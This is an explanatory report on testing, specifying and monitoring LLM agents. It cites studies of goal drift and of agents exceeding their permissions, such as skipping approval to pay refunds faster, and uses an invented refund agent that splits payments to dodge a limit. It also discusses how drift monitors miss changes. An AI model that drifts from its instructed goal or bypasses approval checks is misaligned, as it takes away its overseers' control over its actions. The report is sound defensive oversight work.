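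*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a warship. An agent maintains a picture of nearby vessels and passes it from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own earlier inferences without marking them, so the incoming officer can't tell them from observations. Freezing the memory would restore the agent that the testers approved, but the navy wanted the memory so that each new watch could build on the last.

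Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by changing only the memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's tool arguments in five ordinary runs with those in runs that include a biasing memory, especially the arguments that affect security. *DriftGuard* (2026) separates action drift from outcome drift. Action drift is a change that the memory causes in the agent's choice of tool, the arguments or the way the agent organises its calls. Outcome drift is a resulting change in security or in the result of the task. If the shop's agent remembers that a customer prefers short messages, its actions change harmlessly. The note about kettle refunds also changes the outcome, because money leaves the shop without approval.

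### When the working goal shifts

During a long run, an agent may begin to act on a different goal from the one in its instructions. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested it with a simulated investment fund. The instructions give the agent one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails then press it towards another, such as profit, though none directly orders it to change goals. The drift score is

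*GD* = max(*φ*_b − *φ*_e, 0)

where *φ*_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and *φ*_e is the share under pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions only told the agent to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o above 0.9 and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini between 0.5 and 0.6. A stronger prompt telling the agent to ignore emissions completely greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier activity. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

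Small scores on this measure do not necessarily indicate drift. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging, so ordinary variability can produce a positive score. If an agent were equally likely to invest 70 or 90 percent in each baseline run and each pressured run, the average score would be 0.05 even though the pressure had no effect.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated thousands of times. The original instruction was just as far back in the input, but the agents drifted much less in nearly every case. They then restored the phase, keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' responses with nonsense. Drift grew with the amount of nonsense, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind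 this explanation were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps, though GPT-4o mini still did. The experimenters then had each newer model continue for ten steps from the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The results show that a model can pass a test from a clean start and fail when it takes over another model's work. They don't show how common this is, because the inherited record came from a single run, and an inherited record had a quite different effect in a second simulation, about ordering patients in an emergency room. A company that used a cheap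 model to open conversations and a better one to finish them would have to test the two together.

A model's settings can also change its behaviour. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions partway through a run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal without extended reasoning but usually adopted the new one with it.

Behaviour doesn't necessarily get steadily worse as a run gets longer. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that adversarial pressure made every model violate its instructions more often, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These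 breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was. An average over many runs would show a mild decline, even though most runs went well and a few collapsed.

Drift can also look like an effort to complete the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions during tasks with several tool calls. Three language models judged 600 runs with such violations and classed 85.4 percent of the first violations as steps that served the task, with no sign of a competing error. The study included only tasks that had produced violations in at least two of eight runs, so the shop can't use it to estimate how often violations will occur. But the results do suggest that an agent may skip the approval request to get the customer's refund out faster.

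### How to tell drift from variability

A difference between two weeks of an agent's records may be only normal variation between runs. Richard and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an agent is stable should be able to tell a real change from noise (discrimination), find its cause and judge whether it was justified (diagnosis), and remove a bad change everywhere it has spread (correction). They based this list on a review of 240 testing practices from 26 public documents. They ran no experiments and inferred many of the difficulties with existing methods from the properties of agents, so it remains open whether today's methods can meet these requirements.

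Discrimination has four steps:

1. Fix the model version, the prompts, the tools and the starting memory.
2. Run the agent many times and record how often each behaviour occurs. This is the baseline.
3. Once the agent is in use, divide its records into windows, such as 100 conversations each, and measure how far each window is from the baseline.
4. Raise an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold that ordinary scatter rarely reaches.

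The measure of distance depends on the behaviour. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses a chi-squared test for how often an agent calls each tool and edit distance for the order of the calls. Another common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* is the baseline frequency of behaviour *i*, *qᵢ* is its frequency in the new window and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σᵢ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

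The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no behaviour in common.

Suppose the shop records only the first tool its agent calls in each conversation, because calls within a conversation depend on one another and counting them all would make the sample look larger than it is. In this invented example, the agent initially starts with `find_order` in 80 percent of conversations and `send_message` in 20 percent. After some change, the true frequencies become 70 and 30 percent. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.0097.

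The shop never sees the true frequencies, only a sample. Even if nothing has changed, a window of 100 conversations might contain 15 or 26 that start with a message. With a threshold of 0.005, the alarm sounds at 13 or fewer, or at 28 or more. With a threshold of 0.010, it sounds at 11 or fewer, or at 31 or more. The binomial distribution then gives the error rates:

| Conversations per window | Alarm threshold | False alarms per window if nothing changed | Chance of missing the change in one window |
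|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 8% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2% | 55% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.1% | 10% |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but makes the rule miss the change more often. A larger window reduces both errors but takes longer to fill. If the shop handles 100 conversations a day, the first rule gives a false alarm about every 12 days and the second about every 53. The third almost never gives one, but the agent may behave differently for four days before the first window is full.

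These figures assume that the shop knows its baseline exactly, that conversations are independent and that the change is sudden. Real detectors can do much worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms on long dialogues, which are simpler than the work of an agent with tools. In one experiment, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the best configuration detected only 6.7 percent of the changes. Another experiment took alarm rules developed on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16 of 18, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. After a model upgrade, the shop would probably also have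 to retune its alarm.

Borrowed thresholds are risky for the same reason. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to monitor models that grade other models' work, and suspends a grader when the divergence exceeds 0.877. If a grader went from passing 90 percent of answers to passing 10 percent, the divergence would be only 0.53, and the system would not suspend the grader.

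Rare failures are also hard to detect from tool frequencies. If the agent began to skip the approval request in one conversation out of 200, the frequencies would barely change. A program that checks every log against the approval rule would catch the first skipped request.

### From an alarm to a cause

In the example, the alarm shows that the agent now writes to more customers before it looks up their orders. It doesn't show why, or whether this is a problem for the shop. The agent's behaviour may have got worse, or more customers may be leaving out their order numbers, in which case it makes sense to ask for them.

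Richard and colleagues describe three ways to investigate why an agent's behaviour changed. From detailed logs, a tester can see which memories and tools the agent used when its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. Replaying a run with the recorded tool responses lets the tester alter one element at a time, though only recorded interactions can be reproduced. State fuzzing alters the contents of memory while keeping the tools and environment the same. Researchers have used it, with a memory-free agent for comparison, to show that accumulated memory causes changes in behaviour. In a deployed system, state fuzzing works best if each memory is labelled with its origin, but such labels are rare.

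Even when the cause of a change is known, someone has to decide whether the change was justified. Richard and colleagues give the example of a military agent that reorders its priorities. It might do so because new intelligence arrived or because it misread the commander's intent, and the new priorities would look the same in both cases. The shop has a better chance of telling the difference if its returns policy is written and dated, because it can check whether the agent's behaviour changed when the policy did.

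Correcting an agent's memory can be difficult because the information spreads. If the shop deletes the note about kettle refunds, the agent may still have a summary based on it, or may have passed the note to another agent. The shop has to decide which version of the memory is valid, then find and remove everything derived from the invalid one before more refunds go out.

### How to keep evidence current

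The simplest remedy is for the owner to freeze the agent by keeping the same model version and resetting its memory after each conversation. But the provider may retire that version, customers will still bring new complaints, and an agent without memory can't recall that it promised someone a replacement last week.

A frozen copy can also serve as a reference while the working agent keeps changing. Richard and colleagues suggest occasionally replaying a sample of live inputs on the copy. If both the working agent and the copy send more messages after a holiday, the customers have probably changed. If only the working agent does, its memory is a likely cause. The comparison takes several runs of each, because even two copies of the same agent would behave differently.

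Another remedy is to limit a claim about an agent to an operating envelope, which is a declared set of tasks, tools, inputs and conditions. Engineers of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain, to specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to agents and argue that leaving the domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on it. Inside the domain, they would also limit how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. Limiting the steps gives goal drift less time to develop.

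The shop's envelope might cover written complaints in English about orders under 500 dollars, handled by one named model version with the four existing tools and at most 20 tool calls. Software can check each of these conditions and pass everything else to a person. A claim limited to "ordinary complaints" would be hard to enforce because software could not check that condition. Some changes also happen inside the envelope, such as when customers begin to report a new kind of fault. Bensalem and colleagues list the effect of drift on such guarantees as an open problem.

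When the agent has changed for good reason, the owner can re-baseline by measuring it again and using the new results as the reference. Doing this automatically is dangerous because a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline. Suppose the share of conversations that start with a message rises from 20 percent by one percentage point a week, and the shop resets its baseline every week. The first week's divergence is about 0.0001, far below either threshold in the example, and later weekly divergences are no larger. After 20 weeks the share has reached 40 percent without an alarm. Comparing each window with the original baseline as well would have exposed the trend, so the shop should keep that baseline even after it adopts a new one.

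Finally, evidence can have an expiry date. The shop might decide that its measured refund accuracy is valid for three months, or until the model, the tools or the returns policy changes, or until a drift alarm sounds, whichever comes first. The fixed date covers changes that nobody declared and no alarm detected. Richard and colleagues add that a named person should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also describe change-control plans, which approve a limited range of modifications in advance so that small updates don't all require a full retest. They consider it unresolved how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test. For the shop, this would depend on the cost of a wrong refund and how many the agent could issue before the next measurement.

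## What makes a behaviour ready to be specified?

Measuring a property again after every change of model, tool or policy costs money, so the shop's owner would want to know beforehand which properties are worth measuring. A property is ready to be specified if it is precise, inspectable, and either stable enough to measure or enforceable by software outside the model. The published criteria come from requirements engineering, the testing of complex systems and recent proposals for agents, but each set covers only part of this definition.

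### Criteria for a good requirement

Engineers had rules for writing requirements long before language models. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements, covers the characteristics of individual requirements and of sets of requirements. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE)'s *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) defines nine characteristics for individual requirements. Each requirement should be necessary, appropriately detailed, unambiguous, complete, singular (it states one thing), feasible, verifiable, correct, and written to a standard pattern. A correct requirement accurately represents the need behind it. A requirement is verifiable if someone can show, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the system, that the system meets it.

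Not all of the shop's candidates have these characteristics. The same-order property is unambiguous, singular and verifiable, but it is unnecessary because it meets none of the shop's needs. The resolution property is necessary but ambiguous, because the customer may consider the problem solved when the money arrives, while the shop may consider it solved when the conversation closes.

INCOSE also has wording rules, which discourage vague adjectives such as "adequate" and "reasonable" and undefined time words such as "before" and "after". The "prior" in the approval rule's "prior approval" is an undefined time word. The rule doesn't define how long an approval lasts, so one from last year would count.

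Another of these rules warns against unachievable absolutes such as "never" and "100% reliability". Whether an absolute is achievable depends on which part of the system must comply. Nobody can rely on a language model never to attempt an unapproved refund, but the refund software can refuse every one. INCOSE advises making the responsible part of the system the subject of the sentence. So "the refund software refuses any unapproved refund above 100 dollars" is a better requirement than "the agent makes no unapproved refund above 100 dollars", although both prohibit the same payments.

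None of the nine characteristics concerns change over time, so a requirement can have all of them even if the behaviour it describes differs from one run to the next.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

Richard and colleagues address that problem more directly. They drew eight assumptions that testers usually make about a system from their review of testing practices, and they argue that agents weaken all eight. The shop examples below are this report's own.

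| Assumption | What the tester takes for granted | How the shop's agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Behaviour falls into classes, and one test can stand for a whole class | Refunds of 90 and 140 dollars look like the same action, but only one needs approval |
| Specifiable inputs | The tester knows in advance what the system will receive | The agent chooses which orders to look up, and so chooses part of its own input |
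| Fixed integration surface | The system keeps the tools and services it had during the test | Someone adds a tool that issues store credit |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | The runs share a memory, so each run affects the next |
| Evidence currency | Test results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent stores a note that changes its later behaviour |
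| Fixed objective | The goal stays the same from test design to the end of the run | The agent starts to favour short conversations over good ones |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | A second agent summarises complaints and leaves out the order number |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | The supervisor gets so many approval requests that they stop reading them |

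On composability, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. The attacker chose the combination to do harm, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary combinations go wrong.

The eight assumptions concern a whole system, but a single property may depend on only a few of them. For example, once the refund software enforces the approval rule, the rule no longer depends on repeatable runs, an unchanged memory or a fixed objective. It still depends on the fixed integration surface, because a new store-credit tool would let the agent give away money without going through the refund software. It also depends on supervisability, because approval is a weak check if nobody reads the request. The resolution property depends on nearly all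 eight. An agent can therefore violate most of the assumptions and still have some properties that are ready to be specified.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They find no support in the documented record for broad claims about how an agent system behaves, but think that narrower claims are within reach if the methods mature. Three of these concern specifiability:

- People trust the agent only for a limited role and context (a bounded mission envelope).
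- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable (trajectory-grounded correctness).
- Software checks high-consequence actions against formal or semi-formal rules before they take effect (executable constraints).

In the shop, the second of these would catch an agent that pays the right amount but asks for approval afterwards, and the third would stop the payment. Richard and colleagues add that a goal in ordinary language is not specific enough for a prover to work with, so they would use executable constraints for the limits on the agent's conduct but not for its overall goal.

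### Writing the property as a contract

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* offers a template for recording such limits. It adapts "design by contract", a method from the 1980s in which each piece of a program states what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. A contract for an agent has five parts:

*b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*)

*C* is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must have. *I* is the request or event that starts the work. *A* is the set of acceptable outcomes. *V* is the procedure for judging a run, and *G* contains absolute prohibitions and limits on time, cost and tool calls. For a broken kettle, *C* might require a verified customer and a readable order record, and *A* might contain a refund, a replacement, a refusal with reasons and a transfer to a person.

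Because *A* is a set, a run can pass by any valid route. Doing the steps in a different order doesn't fail a run unless the contract requires a particular order. In one of the paper's examples, a program has to place 1,300 kilowatts of demand in two data centres with 1,000 and 500 kilowatts free. The test accepts any split that adds up to 1,300 and stays within both limits.

*V* returns Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. For a safety rule, an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure. For a quality rule, the tester leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately, because the pass rate alone can mislead. If 86 of 100 runs pass, 4 fail and 10 are indeterminate, the pass rate is 86 out of 90, or 96 percent. That meets a 95 percent threshold, although only 86 of the 100 runs are known to have passed.

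The template also distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. In a second version of the data-centre example, the demand is 600 kilowatts, one site has 400 free, and the record for the other is missing. Code written in a common style treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The contract version reported insufficient evidence and named the site with the missing record. When the second site really had nothing free, both programs correctly reported the shortage. The test did not use a language model, so it illustrates the rule but does not measure how well agents follow it.

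The difference between an event that didn't happen and one that wasn't recorded affects whether a property is inspectable. If the shop's approval log is empty, either no supervisor approved anything or the logging failed. A checker that treats every missing approval as a refusal will raise false alarms. A checker that treats every missing refund entry as "no refund" is more dangerous, because it will pass runs in which money left the shop unrecorded.

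### Can the specification tell good runs from bad ones?

A contract can be complete in form and still permit the wrong behaviour. In *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, a paper about agents that write software, Britto (2026) calls this the gap in specification adequacy. Britto asks how a system could determine that a specification is "complete, correct, consistent, and discriminating" enough to hand over the work. A discriminating specification separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Britto suggests searching for counterexamples and comparing interpretations that different parties reached independently.

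An opinion piece published by O'Reilly recommends a low-effort way to start, in which one agent drafts the specification and another looks for ways to meet the written criteria while violating the intent. A person then judges the results.

The approval rule would not survive this treatment. Its known defects are that the agent can split a large refund into two small ones or use one approval twice. There is another. Suppose the supervisor approves 140 dollars and the agent, transposing two digits, refunds 410. The rule asks only for an earlier approval on the same order, so the run passes. A better version sets a ceiling on the total. At every refund, it requires

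*R* ≤ max(100, *A*)

where *R* is everything refunded so far on that order, including the new payment, and *A* is the highest total that a supervisor has approved for it, or 0 if there is no approval. With an approval for 140 dollars, a refund of 410 fails, and so does a second refund of 140, which would bring the total to 280. Two unapproved refunds of 70 dollars fail at the second payment.

With this correction, the shop has to record each order's whole payment history for the checker. The log of a single conversation is no longer enough, because two separate conversations might each refund 70 dollars on the same order. Barke and Murali describe the same problem with budgets, where each purchase may be valid on its own while the total exceeds the limit.

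### Why repeatable descriptions say less

Describing the agent's behaviour in less detail can reveal a stable property. Suppose the shop replays the kettle complaint ten times and gets these results. In six runs, the agent looks up the order, gets approval, pays a refund and writes to the customer. In three, it writes to the customer first and then does the same. In one, it looks up the order twice. It refunds 140 dollars in seven runs and 120 dollars in the other three, always with sufficient approval, and it words its messages differently every time.

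| Description of the run | Different results in ten runs | Entropy (bits) | Pairs of runs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text, including messages | 10 | 3.32 | 0% |
| Tool calls with arguments, ignoring message wording | 5 | 2.12 | 18% |
| Order of tools | 3 | 1.30 | 40% |
| Whether the approval rule holds | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Whether the agent does something | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is. If result *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

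*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Entropy is 0 when the result is always the same and 1 bit for a fair coin. An estimate from ten runs can't exceed 3.32 bits (log₂ 10), so the true entropy of the exact text is probably much higher.

A coarser description can never have more entropy than the finer one it comes from. Let *T* be the full trace and *D* a description that a fixed procedure computes from it, such as the order of the tools. Anyone who knows *T* also knows *D*, so adding *D* provides no new information:

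*H*(*T*) = *H*(*T*, *D*) = *H*(*D*) + *H*(*T* | *D*) ≥ *H*(*D*)

The term *H*(*T* | *D*) is the uncertainty about the trace that remains once *D* is known, and it can't be negative. Descriptions also repeat across runs at least as often as traces do, because two runs with identical traces must have identical descriptions. Drift between two periods, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, can't increase when the description becomes coarser. As expected, Yagubyan's measurements show that tool order is more consistent than arguments and that message wording is the least consistent, although those scores are not entropies.

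The proof requires a fixed procedure for judging traces. A language model used as the judge may give different verdicts on identical traces, so its verdicts can vary more than the behaviour does.

Low entropy also doesn't show that a behaviour is good. An agent that skipped the approval request every time would also score 0 bits on the approval rule. The behaviour in the last row of the table is perfectly repeatable but useless as a specification, because any agent that runs at all will satisfy it.

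How useful a description is for specifying a behaviour depends on which differences it discards. The sequence of tool calls gives more detail than a single yes or no, but it omits the amount of money. An agent that looks up an order, pays a refund and writes to the customer follows the approval rule if the refund is 90 dollars and breaks it if the refund is 140. The sequence can also vary when compliance does not. In the ten replayed runs, the agent used three different sequences and followed the rule in all of them.

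A suitable description is therefore the coarsest one that never puts an acceptable run and an unacceptable run in the same class. Richard and colleagues give a military example of a description that is too coarse. A planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas, and to move the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force commits itself. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and checks only one could miss the dangerous one. Barke and Murali describe a log that is also too coarse. It contains only emails read and emails sent, so an agent that leaks a password between the two looks the same as one that doesn't. They suggest that the designer could prohibit every action the specification doesn't explicitly allow, so that a gap in the specification blocks a harmless action instead of allowing a harmful one.

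The right level of description also depends on what the owner cares about. The approval rule held in all ten runs, but in three of them the agent paid the customer 20 dollars less for the same broken kettle. An owner who wants to treat customers alike needs a description that includes the amount paid, and the agent's behaviour is not stable under that description.

### A checklist in five questions

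The following checklist is a synthesis of these criteria and not a published standard.

1. Can someone write the property as a predicate, so that it is true or false of every trace or set of traces? Two people who classify the same runs independently should agree. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* takes persistent disagreement between experts as a likely sign of an ambiguous rule.
2. Does the record settle it? The owner should list every fact that the predicate needs and find where the system stores it, including how the record shows that a look-up failed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* would block a release while the source of any required fact remains unverified.
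3. Is there a trustworthy test oracle? A short program is enough for a rule about logged events. Any oracle that relies on judgement needs a trial on cases with known answers. Britto warns that if one family of models produces the specification, the tests and the evaluation, all of them may repeat the same mistake.
4. Is the property's frequency stable over repeated runs and over the operating envelope? If it isn't, can software outside the model enforce the property regardless?
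5. Does the property capture what people care about? The owner should look for bad runs that satisfy it and good runs that violate it.

The questions are ordered roughly from least to most work. The first three take some thought and a handful of logs, while measuring stability may take hundreds of runs. The final question comes last because people can't judge a property properly until someone has stated it exactly, and their answer often means rewording the property and going through the list again. Still, considering that question briefly before the stability runs would help the owner avoid measuring something that nobody wants.

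### Sorting the shop's four properties

| Property | Predicate | Record | Oracle | Stable or enforceable | Worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule, corrected | Yes | Yes, with the order's payment history | A short program | Enforceable | Yes |
| Same-order property | Yes | Yes | A short program | Unstable, and enforceable only by a fixed script | No |
| Resolution property | Not as worded | No | A person who follows up | Unknown | Yes |
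| Honesty property | Not as worded | No | None that is reliable | Unknown | Yes |

Only the approval rule is ready, because the refund software can enforce it. The owner still has to write down how long an approval lasts and make sure no other tool can pay out money.

The same-order property passes the first three questions more easily than any other, but only part of it is worth keeping. That part is the requirement that approval come before a large refund, which the approval rule already includes. The shop could enforce the whole property by replacing the agent's choices with a fixed script, but then it would hardly need an agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends comparing such designs and choosing an agent only if its benefits justify the extra cost and complexity.

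The resolution property fails as worded, but the owner can replace it with a narrower predicate, such as "the customer does not contact the shop about this order again within 14 days". A program can check this if the shop records every email, call and chat under the order number. The shop can then measure how often it holds and watch for drift. However, the replacement counts a customer who gives up in disgust as a success, and one who writes to say thank you as a failure. The owner could find out how common each error is by phoning a random sample of customers. If the errors are frequent, or become more frequent after a change to the agent, a steady score on the replacement is weak evidence that customers are satisfied.

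The honesty property fails the first two questions because the record doesn't contain what the agent judged to be true. Again, a narrower property can pass, such as "the refund amount stated in the message equals the amount paid". The shop can enforce this by having software insert the amount from the payment record into the message. This prevents one kind of false statement, but the agent can still mislead in other ways, for instance about whether the customer was entitled to a replacement.

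Both replacements are more precise than the originals because they omit part of what the originals covered, so the owner has to decide whether what remains is still worth checking. For open-ended work, the O'Reilly piece recommends specifying boundaries rather than outcomes: what must be true, what must not happen, what evidence the agent needs, and which decisions are left to a person.

### No agreed thresholds, and few tests

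The checklist doesn't define how much stability is enough, and the sources mostly leave that decision to someone else. INCOSE refers to the satisfaction of the approving authority. Richard and colleagues consider only whether testers can characterise a property, and leave the acceptable value to whoever decides to put the system into service.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires a pass rate of 100 percent for safety rules and gives 95 percent as an example for quality rules. Testers run each case three to five times, and the case passes only if every run passes. The strictness of the 95 percent threshold therefore depends on the number of runs. If every case has the same chance of success, the agent must succeed in 98.3 percent of individual runs to meet the threshold with three runs per case, and in 99.0 percent with five. The paper describes the 95 percent figure as only a rough guide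 when there are few scenarios.

It treats the safety threshold as absolute, but a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 1 percent of its runs, and the tester tries 20 cases five times each. If the runs are independent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of completing all 100 without a violation (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A shop that then used the agent for 100 conversations a day would see about one violation daily.

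There is also little evidence that properties that meet such criteria are easier to verify. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* reports one case study that used no language model and another that used invented numbers. It calls a controlled study the most important next step. Britto describes the proposed architecture as a hypothesis.

Researchers could test the checklist directly. They could collect several dozen candidate properties for real agents, have independent raters apply the checklist, and then give every property to a team that tries to prove, enforce or measure it without knowing the ratings. The study would have to include properties the raters rejected to show whether those rejections were justified. It should also count cases of what Britto calls false assurance, which here would mean that the team reported success and the agent later did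 something the property was supposed to prevent.

Without such a study, an owner can trust some negative answers more than a full set of positive ones. If a property depends on a fact that nobody records, no method can check the property until someone records that fact. A property with positive answers to all five questions may still be too hard to prove, or violated too rarely to measure.

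## Which properties can be guaranteed whatever the model does?

The corrected approval rule was the only one of the shop's four candidate properties that was ready to specify, because the refund software can enforce it. When software enforces a property, nobody has to measure how often the model complies with it. But software can enforce only properties of a certain logical form, which computer scientists identified long before language models existed.

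### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

A safety property rules out some bad event. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the trace already violates it, and no continuation can undo the violation. The approval rule is a safety property because once an unapproved refund of 140 dollars has gone out, nothing the agent does can make the run compliant. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published the standard formal account of safety and liveness in 1985.

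A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, such as "the agent eventually confirms every refund in writing". No finite beginning of a trace can violate it, because the confirmation might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays the refund exactly once" means that the agent never pays twice (safety) and eventually pays (liveness).

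The same-order property is neither, because one trace can't show whether it holds. Michael Clarkson and Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties, which are true or false of a set of traces. An owner who wants customers with the same complaint to get the same refund is asking for a hyperproperty. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), also by Schneider, gives information flow as an example. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the log of a single run doesn't contain that.

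Sometimes a stricter rule about single runs removes the need to compare runs. If the software always refunds exactly the price paid for a broken item, two customers who paid the same price get the same refund, and a program can check each refund on its own.

### What a monitor can enforce

The simplest enforcement mechanism is a monitor that checks the agent's actions one at a time and stops the run just before an action that would break the rule. Schneider characterised exactly which policies such monitors can enforce, and all of them are safety properties. Basin et al. (2012), who refine this result, restate it as two conditions. The sequence of actions must contain enough information to decide whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

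The limit follows from what the monitor can observe and do. It observes only the current run, so it can't enforce properties that depend on comparing runs. It can only stop the agent, so it can't enforce a liveness property such as a requirement to send a confirmation. Software that can also insert its own actions can enforce more. For example, it can send a standard confirmation after every payment, so the owner no longer needs the model to do it.

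A deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Confirm every refund eventually" has no moment at which it fails during a run. "Confirm every refund before doing anything else" fails at the first other action. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use both forms in ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written contracts. For the shop, the two rules would be

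G(*refund* → F *confirm*)  and  G(*refund* → X *confirm*)

where G means "at every step", F means "now or later" and X means "at the agent's next action". Under the second rule, ContrAgent rejects any next action except the confirmation. Under the first, it has no violation to block during the run. At the end of the session it asks the agent to send any confirmation that is still missing, and it records a failure if the agent doesn't.

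The version with a deadline still doesn't guarantee that the customer gets a confirmation. If the agent stops after paying, the monitor has no other action to reject, and no confirmation is sent. Deadlines in minutes are even harder to enforce, because time passes even when the monitor halts the agent. If a confirmation is due within ten minutes of the refund and hasn't been sent by then, it is late whether or not the agent was halted.

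### The refund rule as a monitor

Past-time temporal logic suits rules about what must already have happened. Its operator O ("once") means that something is true at this step or was true at an earlier one. The shop's original rule, for every order *o* and amount *m*, is

G(*refund*(*o*, *m*) ∧ *m* > 100 → O *approval*(*o*))

This version has the known defects, such as allowing the agent to split a refund in two. The corrected rule limits the total. If *S* is the amount already refunded on the order before the current step, the rule becomes

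G(*refund*(*o*, *m*) → *S* + *m* ≤ 100 ∨ ∃*a* (*a* ≥ *S* + *m* ∧ O *approval*(*o*, *a*)))

Whenever the agent makes a refund, either the new total is at most 100 dollars or a supervisor has already approved a total at least as large as the new one.

A monitor can check this without storing the whole history. "Once *p*" is true now exactly when *p* is true now or "once *p*" was true one step ago, so one stored bit can stand for the entire past. Because this rule involves amounts, the monitor instead stores two numbers for each order, both starting at 0. One is *S*, and the other is *A*, the highest total that a supervisor has approved. The monitor follows three instructions:

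- When a supervisor approves a total of *a*, set *A* to the larger of *A* and *a*.
- When the agent proposes a refund of *m*, pay it and add *m* to *S* if *S* + *m* ≤ max(100, *A*). Otherwise block it and leave *S* unchanged.
- For any other action, change nothing.

The original kettle run passes:

| Action | Check | Result | *S* after | *A* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order(4471)` | none | allowed | 0 | 0 |
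| `request_approval(4471, 140)` | none | granted | 0 | 140 |
| `refund(4471, 140)` | 0 + 140 ≤ 140 | paid | 140 | 140 |
| `send_message(...)` | none | allowed | 140 | 140 |

A run in which the agent splits the refund does not:

| Action | Check | Result | *S* after | *A* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order(4471)` | none | allowed | 0 | 0 |
| `refund(4471, 70)` | 0 + 70 ≤ 100 | paid | 70 | 0 |
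| `refund(4471, 70)` | 70 + 70 > 100 | blocked | 70 | 0 |

The agent can still recover by asking for approval of the full 140 dollars, which sets *A* to 140 and allows the second refund. If it asks for approval of only the remaining 70 dollars, *A* becomes 70 and the monitor blocks the refund again, so the error message should state the total that needs approval.

The owner can now prove that *S* ≤ max(100, *A*) after every step. The inequality holds at the start, when *S* is 0. An approval can only raise *A*. A refund goes through only if the new total satisfies the inequality, and no other action changes either number. The proof doesn't depend on what the model does, so it applies even if the model makes mistakes, a customer has tricked it or nobody has tested it.

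The guarantee depends on details of the software. If the interface accepts negative amounts, a "refund" of −100 dollars lowers *S* and allows another payment. If two conversations about one order run at the same time, both may read *S* = 0 before either updates it, and each pays 70 dollars. The software therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

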